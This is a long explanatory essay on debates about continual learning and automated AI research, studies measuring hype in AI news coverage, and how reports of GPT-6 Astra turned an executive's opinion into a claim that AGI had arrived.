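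*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* includes an exchange on whether notes could ever be enough for continual learning. One side points out that a model can write itself reminders, such as where to look first when a certain bug recurs. The other replies that this isn't "real" continual learning. With a large enough context window, a model could follow the steps of any computer program, including one that learns, but it needn't understand what the program is doing. Even if models can learn through notes in principle, that is little evidence that they will do it well.

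The experiments so far don't fully support either side. When Fallah and colleagues trained a small model to resist manipulation, changing its weights worked far better than adding examples to its context. But Epoch AI found that newer models take better notes on a board game and improve with practice, which most models couldn't do in July.

Retraining could also work across a whole company. In a reply to Patel's December essay, one reader imagined tens of thousands of copies of a model at work, collecting data for regular training runs. If the system needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn each lesson, 10,000 copies working for a day would still teach it as much as a person learns in ten days. The reader admitted that this works only where many copies can practise the same thing. It would not teach a system to win a war, because nobody can send each copy to a different war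 to practise.

Many ordinary tasks have the same problem on a smaller scale. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist talked about having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argued that the training would fit only one laboratory's way of preparing slides, and that the biologist would need another model for the next small task. People are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for every part of their job.

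Greenblatt thinks models could eventually do this training for themselves. He says people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he sees both as differences of degree. Cost is a separate problem, because chips run a model efficiently when many users share the same weights. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 must produce more than 2,400 sequences of text at once to make full use of the chips. One person with private weights might pay a hundred times as much for each answer. Large firms could avoid this extra cost, and small add-ons such as LoRA might reduce it, but for most individuals notes will probably remain the cheaper option.

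This bears mainly on the economic claim. The strongest version, that AI can't matter much to the economy without continual learning, is already wrong, since frozen models with harnesses do a great deal of commercial programming. The narrower claim that frozen models can't replace most employees outright has held up better.

### Leaving it to automated researchers

In June 2025, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argued in reply to Patel that even if AGI needs continual learning, people may not have to solve it first. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as well as people do. The *AI 2027* author gave the same odds for the end of 2028, expecting AI to soon take over programming, and then the rest of AI research, so that advances due in 2032 would arrive years early. In this forecast, companies would add a round of fine-tuning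 every week, then every day, and later move to a more elegant method.

In December 2025 Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without the basic learning abilities of a child would discover the algorithm for AGI, which had defeated people for the better part of a century. It reminded him of the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. The *AI 2027* author's side argued that the models would only have to speed up ordinary research. If they did most of the coding and helped to analyse experiments, another 5 to 15 years of work might take one to three.

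On November 13, 2026, Patel said that he had changed his mind. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

- The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that its rate of progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in a year, mostly because of its own use of AI.
- In mathematics, models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.
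- AI research suits the same strengths. A mathematician wants new concepts, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes a model better, which it can measure.
- Some past breakthroughs needed persistence more than new theory. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic thinks researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did, since many of them had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism.

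Patel also argues that narrow skill at AI research would have broad effects, just as the transformer had effects outside translation. A system good only at improving AI could therefore lead to a successor good at nearly everything.

He stood by what he had said about current models. Eleven days later he said that they were still worse than people at almost everything, and that their lack of basic learning abilities made them less productive. But he gave up the premise that a system has to learn like a child before it can discover how to build a system that learns that way.

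The evidence for a speed-up has weaknesses. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report shortly before selling shares to the public, and redacted what METR considered its most useful evidence. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but "with substantial uncertainty". In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is making research much easier, but doesn't expect this to lead to a runaway acceleration. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%.

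Cindy Wu objects that choosing what to measure is most of the work. If the measure is bad, an automated researcher will improve the score without improving the model. In his follow-up, Patel replies that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters a new video game.

Progress on some hurdles can be measured faster than on others. An automated researcher could test a model's data efficiency on hundreds of short games overnight. To find out whether a model can learn a job for six months without losing older skills, someone has to run it for six months or find a shorter test that predicts the result. Patel may be right that AI will speed up research in general, but continual learning could still be one of the slower problems to solve.

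### Forecasts that 2026 would be the year

Company researchers were optimistic about continual learning well before Patel was. Transformer reports that in August 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said there was some evidence that it was "not as difficult as it seems". Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away but expected AGI to take another decade.

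With less than a month of the year left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong by any demanding standard. In August Patel still described continual learning as something in the future, and no company seems to have shown a leading model that learns new skills for months without losing old ones. A generous reader could count better notes, built-in memory and Cursor's five-hourly updates as a satisfying solution. But they wouldn't pass Patel's original test, which requires an AI video editor to know his preferences and his audience, after six months, as well as a person would.

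Patel's own forecast from December 2025 was more accurate. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning and that would count as progress. Anthropic's built-in memory for agents comes close to this, although it only stores files. He also thought that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, which is hard to reconcile with his new view that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

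## What studies of news coverage have measured

Most people hear about forecasts like Douglas's and results like Astra's from the news. Researchers have analyzed thousands of articles to test the common complaint that journalists hype AI. Their conclusions seem to conflict, partly because they define "hype" differently.

### Frames and the meanings of hype

In an influential 1993 article, the communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, so as to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it and what to do about it. Two reporters can describe the same result accurately but frame it differently, leaving their readers with different impressions. For example, one could write that Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, and the other that each game cost about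 $340.

People use the word "hype" for at least three things:

- **A positive tone.** *Hype or not?* (2025), which deals with promotional language in biomedical research, looks for value judgments such as "innovative" and "promising".
- **A focus on the future.** Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" for promises about AGI that reach so far ahead that it is nearly impossible to check them now.
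- **An inaccurate claim.** A scientist finds that something might cause cancer, and a journalist writes that it does. *Hype or not?* treats this as exaggeration and keeps it separate from hype.

Counting positive and negative articles doesn't reveal how many of them overstate what AI can do. An enthusiastic product review can be accurate in every detail, and nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will do most office work by 2035. A frightening story can also overstate what AI can do, for example by warning that AI is about to escape human control, which would require it to be extremely capable.

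### How a content analysis works

Most of the evidence comes from content analysis, in which coders record set features of articles so that they can be counted. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) is a typical example. It used a database search to find 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022 whose title or first paragraph dealt with AI. Three graduate students recorded 40 variables for the articles, including whether benefits or costs were more prominent. Under the coding rules, a possible benefit counted as much as a certain one unless the article called it unlikely.

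Researchers also check whether different coders give the same article the same label. Simple percentages can mislead, because coders sometimes agree by luck. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each call 80% of articles positive. They would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. Vicsek and colleagues used a similar measure, and their scores were generally above 0.80, which is high.

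High agreement shows that the coders understood the rules in the same way, but the rules may not cover what a reader wants to know. None of the 40 variables in this example seems to have recorded whether a statement about AI was true.

### Three US newspapers before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues describe the coverage as cautious, although benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Much of this lead comes from the Wall Street Journal, which published almost half the sample and gave more prominence to benefits in 58% of its articles, compared with 38% at the New York Times and 29% at the Washington Post. If the three papers were weighted equally, benefits would be more prominent in about 42% of articles and costs in about 40%.

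"Cautious" mainly describes the articles' language. Few articles included grand expectations, and these were usually limited to a sentence or two linked to someone from the industry. More expressed disappointment that AI had fallen short of earlier promises.

The tone varied much more with the people quoted.

| Who the article quotes | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
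| Only people invested in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

"Invested" includes university researchers describing systems they are building. The table doesn't prove that quoting developers makes an article positive, because a short report on a product launch is likely to be upbeat and to quote only the company, whoever writes it. Journalists can also depart from their sources' views. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38% in the New York Times still emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

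The sample ended five months before ChatGPT launched. More than half the articles mentioned shortcomings of AI, and 90% were mainly about the present. Vicsek and colleagues point out that this focus can suggest to readers that the future will be much the same. They also classify a November 2021 statement that AI "will change the world" as hype, though few people would now call it exaggerated. The cautious articles may have described the AI of the time fairly but still left readers unprepared for what came next.

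### Coverage around the launch of ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. It uses 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News and the Times of India. The abstract reports a tenfold rise in media attention, but the monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. Part of the rise could come from using Google to find the articles, since it may favour newer pages.

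They then had software label the frames in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A frame here is the linguistic kind, a type of situation that a word brings to mind, rather than Entman's. The verb "warn", for example, brings to mind a speaker, a listener and a danger. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became three times as common relative to other frames.

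Two people also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two-thirds of the later ones. In the rest, AI was helping against a danger or playing no clear role. These figures cover only sentences about danger, so they don't measure how much of all AI news was alarming. Many of the new worries were about cheating and fraud, which chatbots had made easier because they wrote so well.

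The same two people agreed less often on whether a sentence made AI sound human, giving the same label only about 60 to 65% of the time. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute this to their different training. The computer scientist tended to read phrases such as "machine learning" as ordinary technical terms, while the social scientist read them as giving AI human qualities.

### AI news compared with other news

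It is hard to tell whether a third is a high proportion of negative articles without knowing how negative the news usually is. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) provides a comparison. The study used two language models to write a one-sentence moral for each of 8,924 articles about AI and rate its tone. The articles came from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, between January 2022 and September 2024. The study did the same for 4,000 articles that turned up in the search but weren't mainly about AI.

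In North America, 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions. But North American comparison articles on other subjects were negative even more often, at 40.8%. North American articles were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, though the difference was only 5.0 points among articles with the same tone. Most of the negativity in North American AI coverage therefore seems to be a feature of the region's journalism in general.

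Using language models to code text makes large samples practical but adds some uncertainty. The two models' rankings of the most common moral keywords overlapped only slightly to moderately, although human raters found most of the keywords relevant.

### Why the conclusions differ

Older studies, most of which predate ChatGPT, found more positive coverage. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, who found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Nielsen also describes a 2018 study of British news in which nearly 60% of articles followed industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

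João Magalhães and Rik Smit, of the universities of Manchester and Groningen, studied AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, the papers presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain, with governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling over it. Magalhães and Smit argue that "hype" is too simple a description of this coverage. Magalhães also criticises the journalists for treating AI as inevitable, arguing that this serves the interests of large technology companies.

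| Study | Period | What the researchers coded | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brause and colleagues | mostly before ChatGPT | 30 earlier studies | largely positive, with an economic focus |
| Magalhães and Smit | 2020–2023 | themes in three newspapers | AI as inevitable but uncertain |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 2021–2022 | whole articles | slightly more benefits than costs, little grand language |
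| Ryazanov and colleagues | 2022–2023 | sentences that mention AI | more danger after ChatGPT |
| Piper and Pearman | 2022–2024 | the moral and tone of articles | North America the most cautious region |

These results are mostly compatible, since coverage could have been favourable before ChatGPT and more worried afterwards. Results also depend on which outlets a study samples. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) cites a Dutch study in which business newspapers were more favourable to AI than national ones, much like the Wall Street Journal in the American sample. Whether a study classifies articles or sentences also affects its results. An article about a useful medical tool that contains one sentence about risk could count as positive in a study of whole articles and add to the danger figures in a study of sentences.

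The remaining disagreement is mostly about what hype means. Brause and colleagues found a positive tone, which Nielsen takes as support for the complaint about hype. Vicsek and colleagues looked for grand language together with rising attention, and concluded that there was no hype phase in 2021–22, even though the coverage mentioned more benefits than costs. Magalhães and Smit reject the label, but they found coverage that presents AI's impact as unavoidable. That is a strong claim about the future, so someone who looks for grand language, as Vicsek and colleagues did, could call it hype.

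In *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, Ranieri analysed 104 articles from O Globo and Folha de S.Paulo and found the coverage superficial and uncritical, but Magalhães and Smit saw deeper tensions in Folha's coverage.

### What press releases contribute

Research on health news comes closer to measuring accuracy. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 resulting news stories, with the scientific papers behind them. A statement counted as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. The study rated claims about causes on a seven-step scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

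Between 33% and 40% of the press releases were exaggerated, depending on the type of claim. News stories were much more likely to be exaggerated when the press release was.

| Type of exaggeration | News exaggerated, if the release was | News exaggerated, if it wasn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 86% | 10% |

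Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. The association held for causal claims (82% against 16%) and for animal research (72% against 9%) but disappeared for advice. They suspect the coding rule for advice was poor. Under that rule, if a study links chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a journalist who adds a warning not to eat too much counts as exaggerating, because the warning is new advice.

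Neither study proves that the press releases caused the exaggeration, because something in a paper could have misled both the press officer and the journalist. But journalists probably often repeat what they are given. Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on the scientists, who normally approve the releases. They also found no good evidence that exaggeration attracted more coverage, although Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

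The health studies are a good reason to read an AI company's announcement before blaming the journalist, but they don't show how often AI companies exaggerate. Those studies used peer-reviewed papers as their baseline, whereas an AI company launching a model often writes both the announcement and the technical report, and has a financial interest in how people receive them. A news story that repeated exaggerations from the report would count as accurate under this method. However, outsiders can test a released model themselves, as ARC Prize did with Astra, while few reporters could repeat a study on mice.

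### Coverage of AGI, and of the past two years

AGI has received little attention in these studies, partly because journalists used to write about it rarely. Vicsek and colleagues found the term almost absent from their sample, and the few articles that used it tended to criticise AGI as unrealistic. Ryazanov and colleagues found the term in about 1.9% of articles both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, although the number of articles using it rose from 15 to 100.

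Brennen, Howard and Nielsen argue in *What to expect when you're expecting robots* that British news created an expectation of AGI without using the term, through its choice of sources and comparisons. They call the result a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", meaning a collection of technologies that can supposedly solve nearly any problem. In *Expecting AGI*, Watters examines how US national newspapers present AGI as urgent and inevitable. *Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (2026) studies how people's exposure to news and entertainment relates to their views of AI.

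Research on the news also takes a long time to appear. Paganoni and Becerra submitted *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* in September 2024, and it was published in 2026. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* has the most recent large sample, 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. That sample ends more than a year before Astra's release, and headlines omit most of the qualifications an article may contain. None of these samples can show whether journalists exaggerated the events of autumn 2026.

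### Measuring accuracy

No study of AI news described here compares what journalists wrote about a system's abilities with what it could do. Sumner and colleagues' method could be adapted for this. Researchers would arrange possible claims about a result from weakest to strongest, as in this example for Astra:

1. It solved some puzzles.
2. It completed nearly all the levels of ARC-AGI-3 with one harness.
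3. It learned those games in fewer actions than people.
4. It can learn any new skill as efficiently as people.
5. It is AGI.

They would then decide which claim the evidence supported on the day of publication and record how much stronger or weaker each story's claim was. For Astra, this would be the third claim once ARC Prize had published its results. Sumner and colleagues counted only statements that were too strong, but a study of AI coverage would also need to count those that were too weak, such as a story that claimed only "some puzzles".

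The hard part would be getting experts to agree on what the evidence supports. They could probably agree on the first three claims, which concern one benchmark. The fourth would require evidence from many other tasks, and the fifth depends on whose definition of AGI the coders use.

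## How reports overstate progress toward AGI

Anyone can apply a scale like this to a single news event by comparing what a system did, what its makers said about it and what the press reported. This helps show where an exaggeration came from. When the US Navy presented an early neural network in 1958, most of the exaggeration came from the people behind the machine. In 2017 a British newspaper put an exaggerated headline on a fairly careful article about DeepMind's work on forgetting. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI made a vague claim about GPT-6 Astra, and others made it more definite.

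### A machine that learned left from right

On July 7, 1958, the Navy held a demonstration for reporters in Washington. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had designed a learning machine called the perceptron. Nobody had built it yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704 computer. The computer received cards with squares marked on either the left or the right side. For the first fifty trials it did not distinguish between them. Then it began to give one response to the left-hand cards and another to the right-hand ones.

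A simplified textbook perceptron shows how little this task requires. Suppose the machine has one sensor on each side, whose signal x is 1 if it detects a mark and 0 if it doesn't. The machine multiplies each signal by a weight w and adds the results. It answers 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. After each card, it adjusts each weight:

w ← w + (correct answer − machine's answer) × x

The correct answer for "left" is 1, and both weights start at zero. The first left-hand card gives a sum of zero, so the machine wrongly answers 0. The rule raises the left weight to 1, and the machine never makes another mistake. But it could never learn to answer 1 when exactly one sensor detects a mark and 0 otherwise. Both weights would have to be above zero, so two marks together would also give a sum above zero.

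Rosenblatt's simulation was more complicated than this, and a computer that changed its own settings through experience was a real advance. The next day's New York Times called it the embryo of a computer that the Navy expected to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Navy planned to spend about a year and $100,000 building a perceptron that could read and write. Later models were expected to recognise people, call out their names and translate speech instantly.

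The Times attributed these forecasts to the Navy and Rosenblatt and described the cards accurately, so a patient reader could work out that the machine had so far learned only to tell left from right. But the article put the forecast in its first sentence and the cards much later, and it quoted no scientist from outside the project.

In a book published in 1962, Rosenblatt blamed the press, complaining that newspapers had shown the discretion of "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and citing an Oklahoma headline about a Frankenstein monster. His complaint is only partly fair because, according to the Times, he himself had said that it was possible in principle to build brains that would be conscious of their existence.

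### A program that learned "like a human"

In March 2017 the Guardian reported on elastic weight consolidation, DeepMind's method for protecting old skills while a network learns new ones, under a headline about an AI program that could "learn like a human". Kirkpatrick and colleagues had shown that one network could learn several Atari games in turn without losing most of what it knew, which is a narrower result. The network still did worse than separate networks trained on one game each.

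The article was much more careful than its headline. It said that the program lacked the general intelligence people use when they meet new challenges, and that it played worse than a program devoted to a single game. It also quoted outside researchers, including Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, who admired the work but didn't think it brought AGI significantly closer, because it didn't show how to generalise from one ability to another.

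At the end of the article, James Kirkpatrick, the paper's lead author, also said the team had shown that the program could learn tasks in sequence, but not that doing so helped it learn them better. His comment cast doubt on the claim in the article's first paragraph that the program used skills from earlier tasks on later ones.

The phrase "like a human" was also wrong about speed. The protection for each game took effect only after 20 million frames of play, which is more than 90 hours at an Atari's 60 frames a second. Human learning involves keeping old skills, applying them to new problems and doing both without enormous amounts of practice. The method improved only the first of these, but the headline presented it as humanlike learning. The paper's title probably added to the exaggeration by using the word "overcoming".

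### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, briefed reporters beforehand, and several published parts of what he said about AGI.

Brockman thought it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people looking back in a couple of years to date AGI's creation to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). His most direct statement was "For me personally, I do think we're there", quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now thought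 it had come in bits and pieces. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

There were qualifications too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, relays a remark from the Washington Post's report, in which Brockman said he would "leave it up to the reader to decide for themselves" whether Astra qualified. Someone at the briefing asked if OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". (This comes from The New Stack's account, which Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes.)

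He was even less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it, or the one after it.

So Brockman personally believed that AGI had arrived or was about to, but he didn't say what he meant by the term. OpenAI claimed less in writing. In the main text of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, it called the model the most intelligent in the world, but used "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks.

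Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, left out the qualifications when he wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reproduces the whole post, which is only a few lines long. The post begins with the Nvidia hardware that OpenAI used to train Astra and ends with the announcement that another 400,000 Nvidia chips will come online next.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. This makes the claim hard to refute, and no particular result can confirm it.

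### How an opinion became an announcement

A short report could still distinguish a company's official position from an executive's personal view. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, published by Android Authority on launch day, Horne (2026) wrote that OpenAI "isn't officially calling Astra AGI" but that its president personally thinks "we're there".

Other reports attributed more to the company. The headline of Fried's Axios article, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), credits the phrase to OpenAI, although the text makes clear that Brockman was giving his personal belief. Ynetnews' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, says it may have reached human-level AI* has the same mismatch between headline and text. It also says that OpenAI had avoided the term AGI for years, but the company defined it in its 2018 charter. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) wrote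 for VentureBeat that the company says Astra "likely marks the onset" of AGI, and gave the charter's definition.

The claim became firmer as outlets summarised other outlets' reports. On September 5 the Chinese portal 新浪网 carried *GPT-6发布，OpenAI总裁布罗克曼自信放话“欢迎来到AGI时代”* (2026), a version of a Business Insider report in which OpenAI "announced" that Astra had reached the milestone the industry wanted most. The next day the news digest Kagi News (2026) reported that OpenAI had said its model "had crossed the threshold" of AGI, and again gave the charter's definition.

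These outlets did not necessarily copy from each other, but their versions can be arranged in order of strength:

1. Brockman thinks AGI is here, and readers can decide for themselves.
2. Brockman says Astra is AGI.
3. OpenAI says Astra is AGI.
4. OpenAI says Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

Each version differs only slightly from the one before, and a writer short of space could make the change without noticing. But by the fourth, an opinion has become a factual claim about the labour market that Brockman hadn't made and OpenAI hadn't tried to prove.

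OpenAI has little reason to complain about the third version. Brockman was its president, speaking at its own briefing, and he ended with a line that was bound to become a headline. Reporters were entitled to connect the "AGI era" with OpenAI, but they needed to add a few words saying that he had declined to make a formal declaration.

Reporters also had to supply the definition Brockman left out, and they chose different ones. Constantin used OpenAI's newer wording, "generally smarter than humans". Forlini wrote that OpenAI once defined AGI as a system that could do *all* economically valuable work as well as humans or better. That differs from the charter, which requires the system to outperform humans, but only at "most" such work. Readers of these articles could therefore disagree about whether Brockman was right while thinking of three different claims.

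### Reports that included doubts

Many outlets report some doubt about the claim, though some give it more substance than others. Kanchwala mentions pushback from AI researchers without naming any. Fried says it remains to be seen whether Astra can do advanced work in the real world without critical errors. Information Age puts the disagreement in its headline and quotes two Australian specialists at length.

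One of them, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He expects people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". He may well be right, but such failures would rule out AGI only under a strict definition. A system could fail at several tasks that children find easy and still meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, or outperform the median adult on most cognitive tasks.

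Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects to both of OpenAI's definitions. She argues that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "smarter than humans" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. Because there is no stable definition or measure by which to judge Astra, she doesn't believe it has achieved AGI. The lack of a stable definition or measure is an equally good reason not to confidently announce or deny that Astra is AGI.

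Musser, writing two weeks after the launch, handles this better by interviewing researchers whose ideas of AGI conflict. Readers learn that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities. This is more useful than counting experts for and against, because it explains why well-informed people can disagree about the same model.

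### Which results belonged to Astra

On September 10, AGI Society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, which most of the launch coverage had not done. It found many such tests, but none that is generally accepted.

- Alan Turing's Imitation Game asks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.
- The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't account for through its design.
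- Nils Nilsson's employment test asks whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do.
- The coffee test, which comes from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, sends a robot into an unfamiliar house to make a cup of coffee.
- Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage list ten very different tasks, and would take success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality.

Astra has strong results in several areas that matter to such tests, including mathematics, computer use and learning unfamiliar games. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, though, AGI Society can cite evidence only from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed. Huang's sentence therefore went beyond what anyone had measured, although the missing results don't show that Astra would fail.

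The comparison also distinguishes Astra from OpenAI's other models. OpenAI disclosed its Navier–Stokes proof within days of the two men's remarks, so readers could easily credit Astra with work that a stronger internal model had done. AGI Society warns that a single system doesn't necessarily have all the abilities that several systems have shown.

Astra does have mathematical results of its own. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186.

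How much the distinction matters depends on the claim. The charter defines AGI as "systems", so someone who thinks the AGI *era* has begun can reasonably count everything OpenAI has built, but someone who says that Astra *is* AGI can't count OpenAI's other systems.

### A benchmark with AGI in its name

The Chinese site 虎嗅网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) said that OpenAI regarded Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as landmark evidence that the AGI era had arrived. OpenAI didn't write this in its launch post, but the benchmark's name makes the mistake easy to make. If the ARC Prize Foundation had named its test "Unfamiliar Games 3", fewer people would have taken a high score to mean that general intelligence had arrived, a reading the foundation repeatedly warned against.

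Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures a specific part of AGI, namely fluid intelligence and how efficiently a system adapts. An earlier result should also have made reporters cautious. TechRepublic notes that Nvidia had recently reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by giving Claude Opus 5 sophisticated memory and tools, although the model scores only about 30% without them. If a near-perfect score were enough for AGI, Nvidia's system would have qualified before Astra.

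Reports of a test result tend to leave out the conditions of the test. OpenAI set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and explained in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra. With the standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scores 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but about 40% of the gap in OpenAI's table comes from the change of harness. Fortune updated Forlini's article the day after the launch to clarify the results and the conditions. The article now gives a score for each harness, though its figure for the standard one is 66%.

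The choice of benchmark matters even more. These figures all come from OpenAI's launch post.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-3 (different harnesses) | 7.8% | 99.9% | – |
| AutomationBench | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 67.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | – | 57.2% | 65.0% |
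| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests, Astra scored 0.3 points higher than its predecessor and 4.5 points lower than Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had already released. A reporter who used only the ARC-AGI-3 scores would conclude that Astra was a different kind of machine from its predecessor. The index may understate the advance, since an average can hide a large gain in one ability. But anyone who thinks Astra's general performance made it AGI has to explain why Claude Fable 5.1 didn't already qualify.

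TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials didn't include a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of economically valuable work. That score was the most relevant number for the charter's definition. OpenAI may have had an innocent reason to leave it out, but reporters who repeated the definition could have asked for the score.

### Human verbs

In 1958 the Times reported that the perceptron would think as the human brain does, and in 2017 the Guardian described a program as learning like a human. Astra has drawn similar comparisons. 虎嗅网 describes it as a PhD-level employee with excellent taste, and a customer quoted by OpenAI says it approaches legal work like "a discerning lawyer".

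These descriptions can be accurate about a particular piece of work and still mislead, because readers assume the rest from what they know about people. A person who learns a game will normally remember it the next week, and a new employee with a doctorate will normally improve over the first year, but a frozen model like Astra can do neither without saved notes.

Writers can't avoid every human verb, and "learn" has been a technical term in AI for decades. But they can add what the system learned, how much practice it needed and whether it kept the skill. For example, "learned to play several Atari games in turn, after days of practice on each" is much more specific than "learns like a human".

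### Sources with money at stake

Huang's post about AGI also advertised Nvidia. His company sells GPUs, the chips that train and run these models, and Information Age told readers that Nvidia was a major partner of OpenAI. Kanchwala mentions that Huang credited Nvidia's hardware, but then says that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 NVLink72 *systems*. Each system links 72 GPUs, so this would mean over seven million GPUs. OpenAI's own figure was more than 100,000 GPUs. Huang's abbreviated wording was easy to misread, and the mistake made the project sound about 72 times larger.

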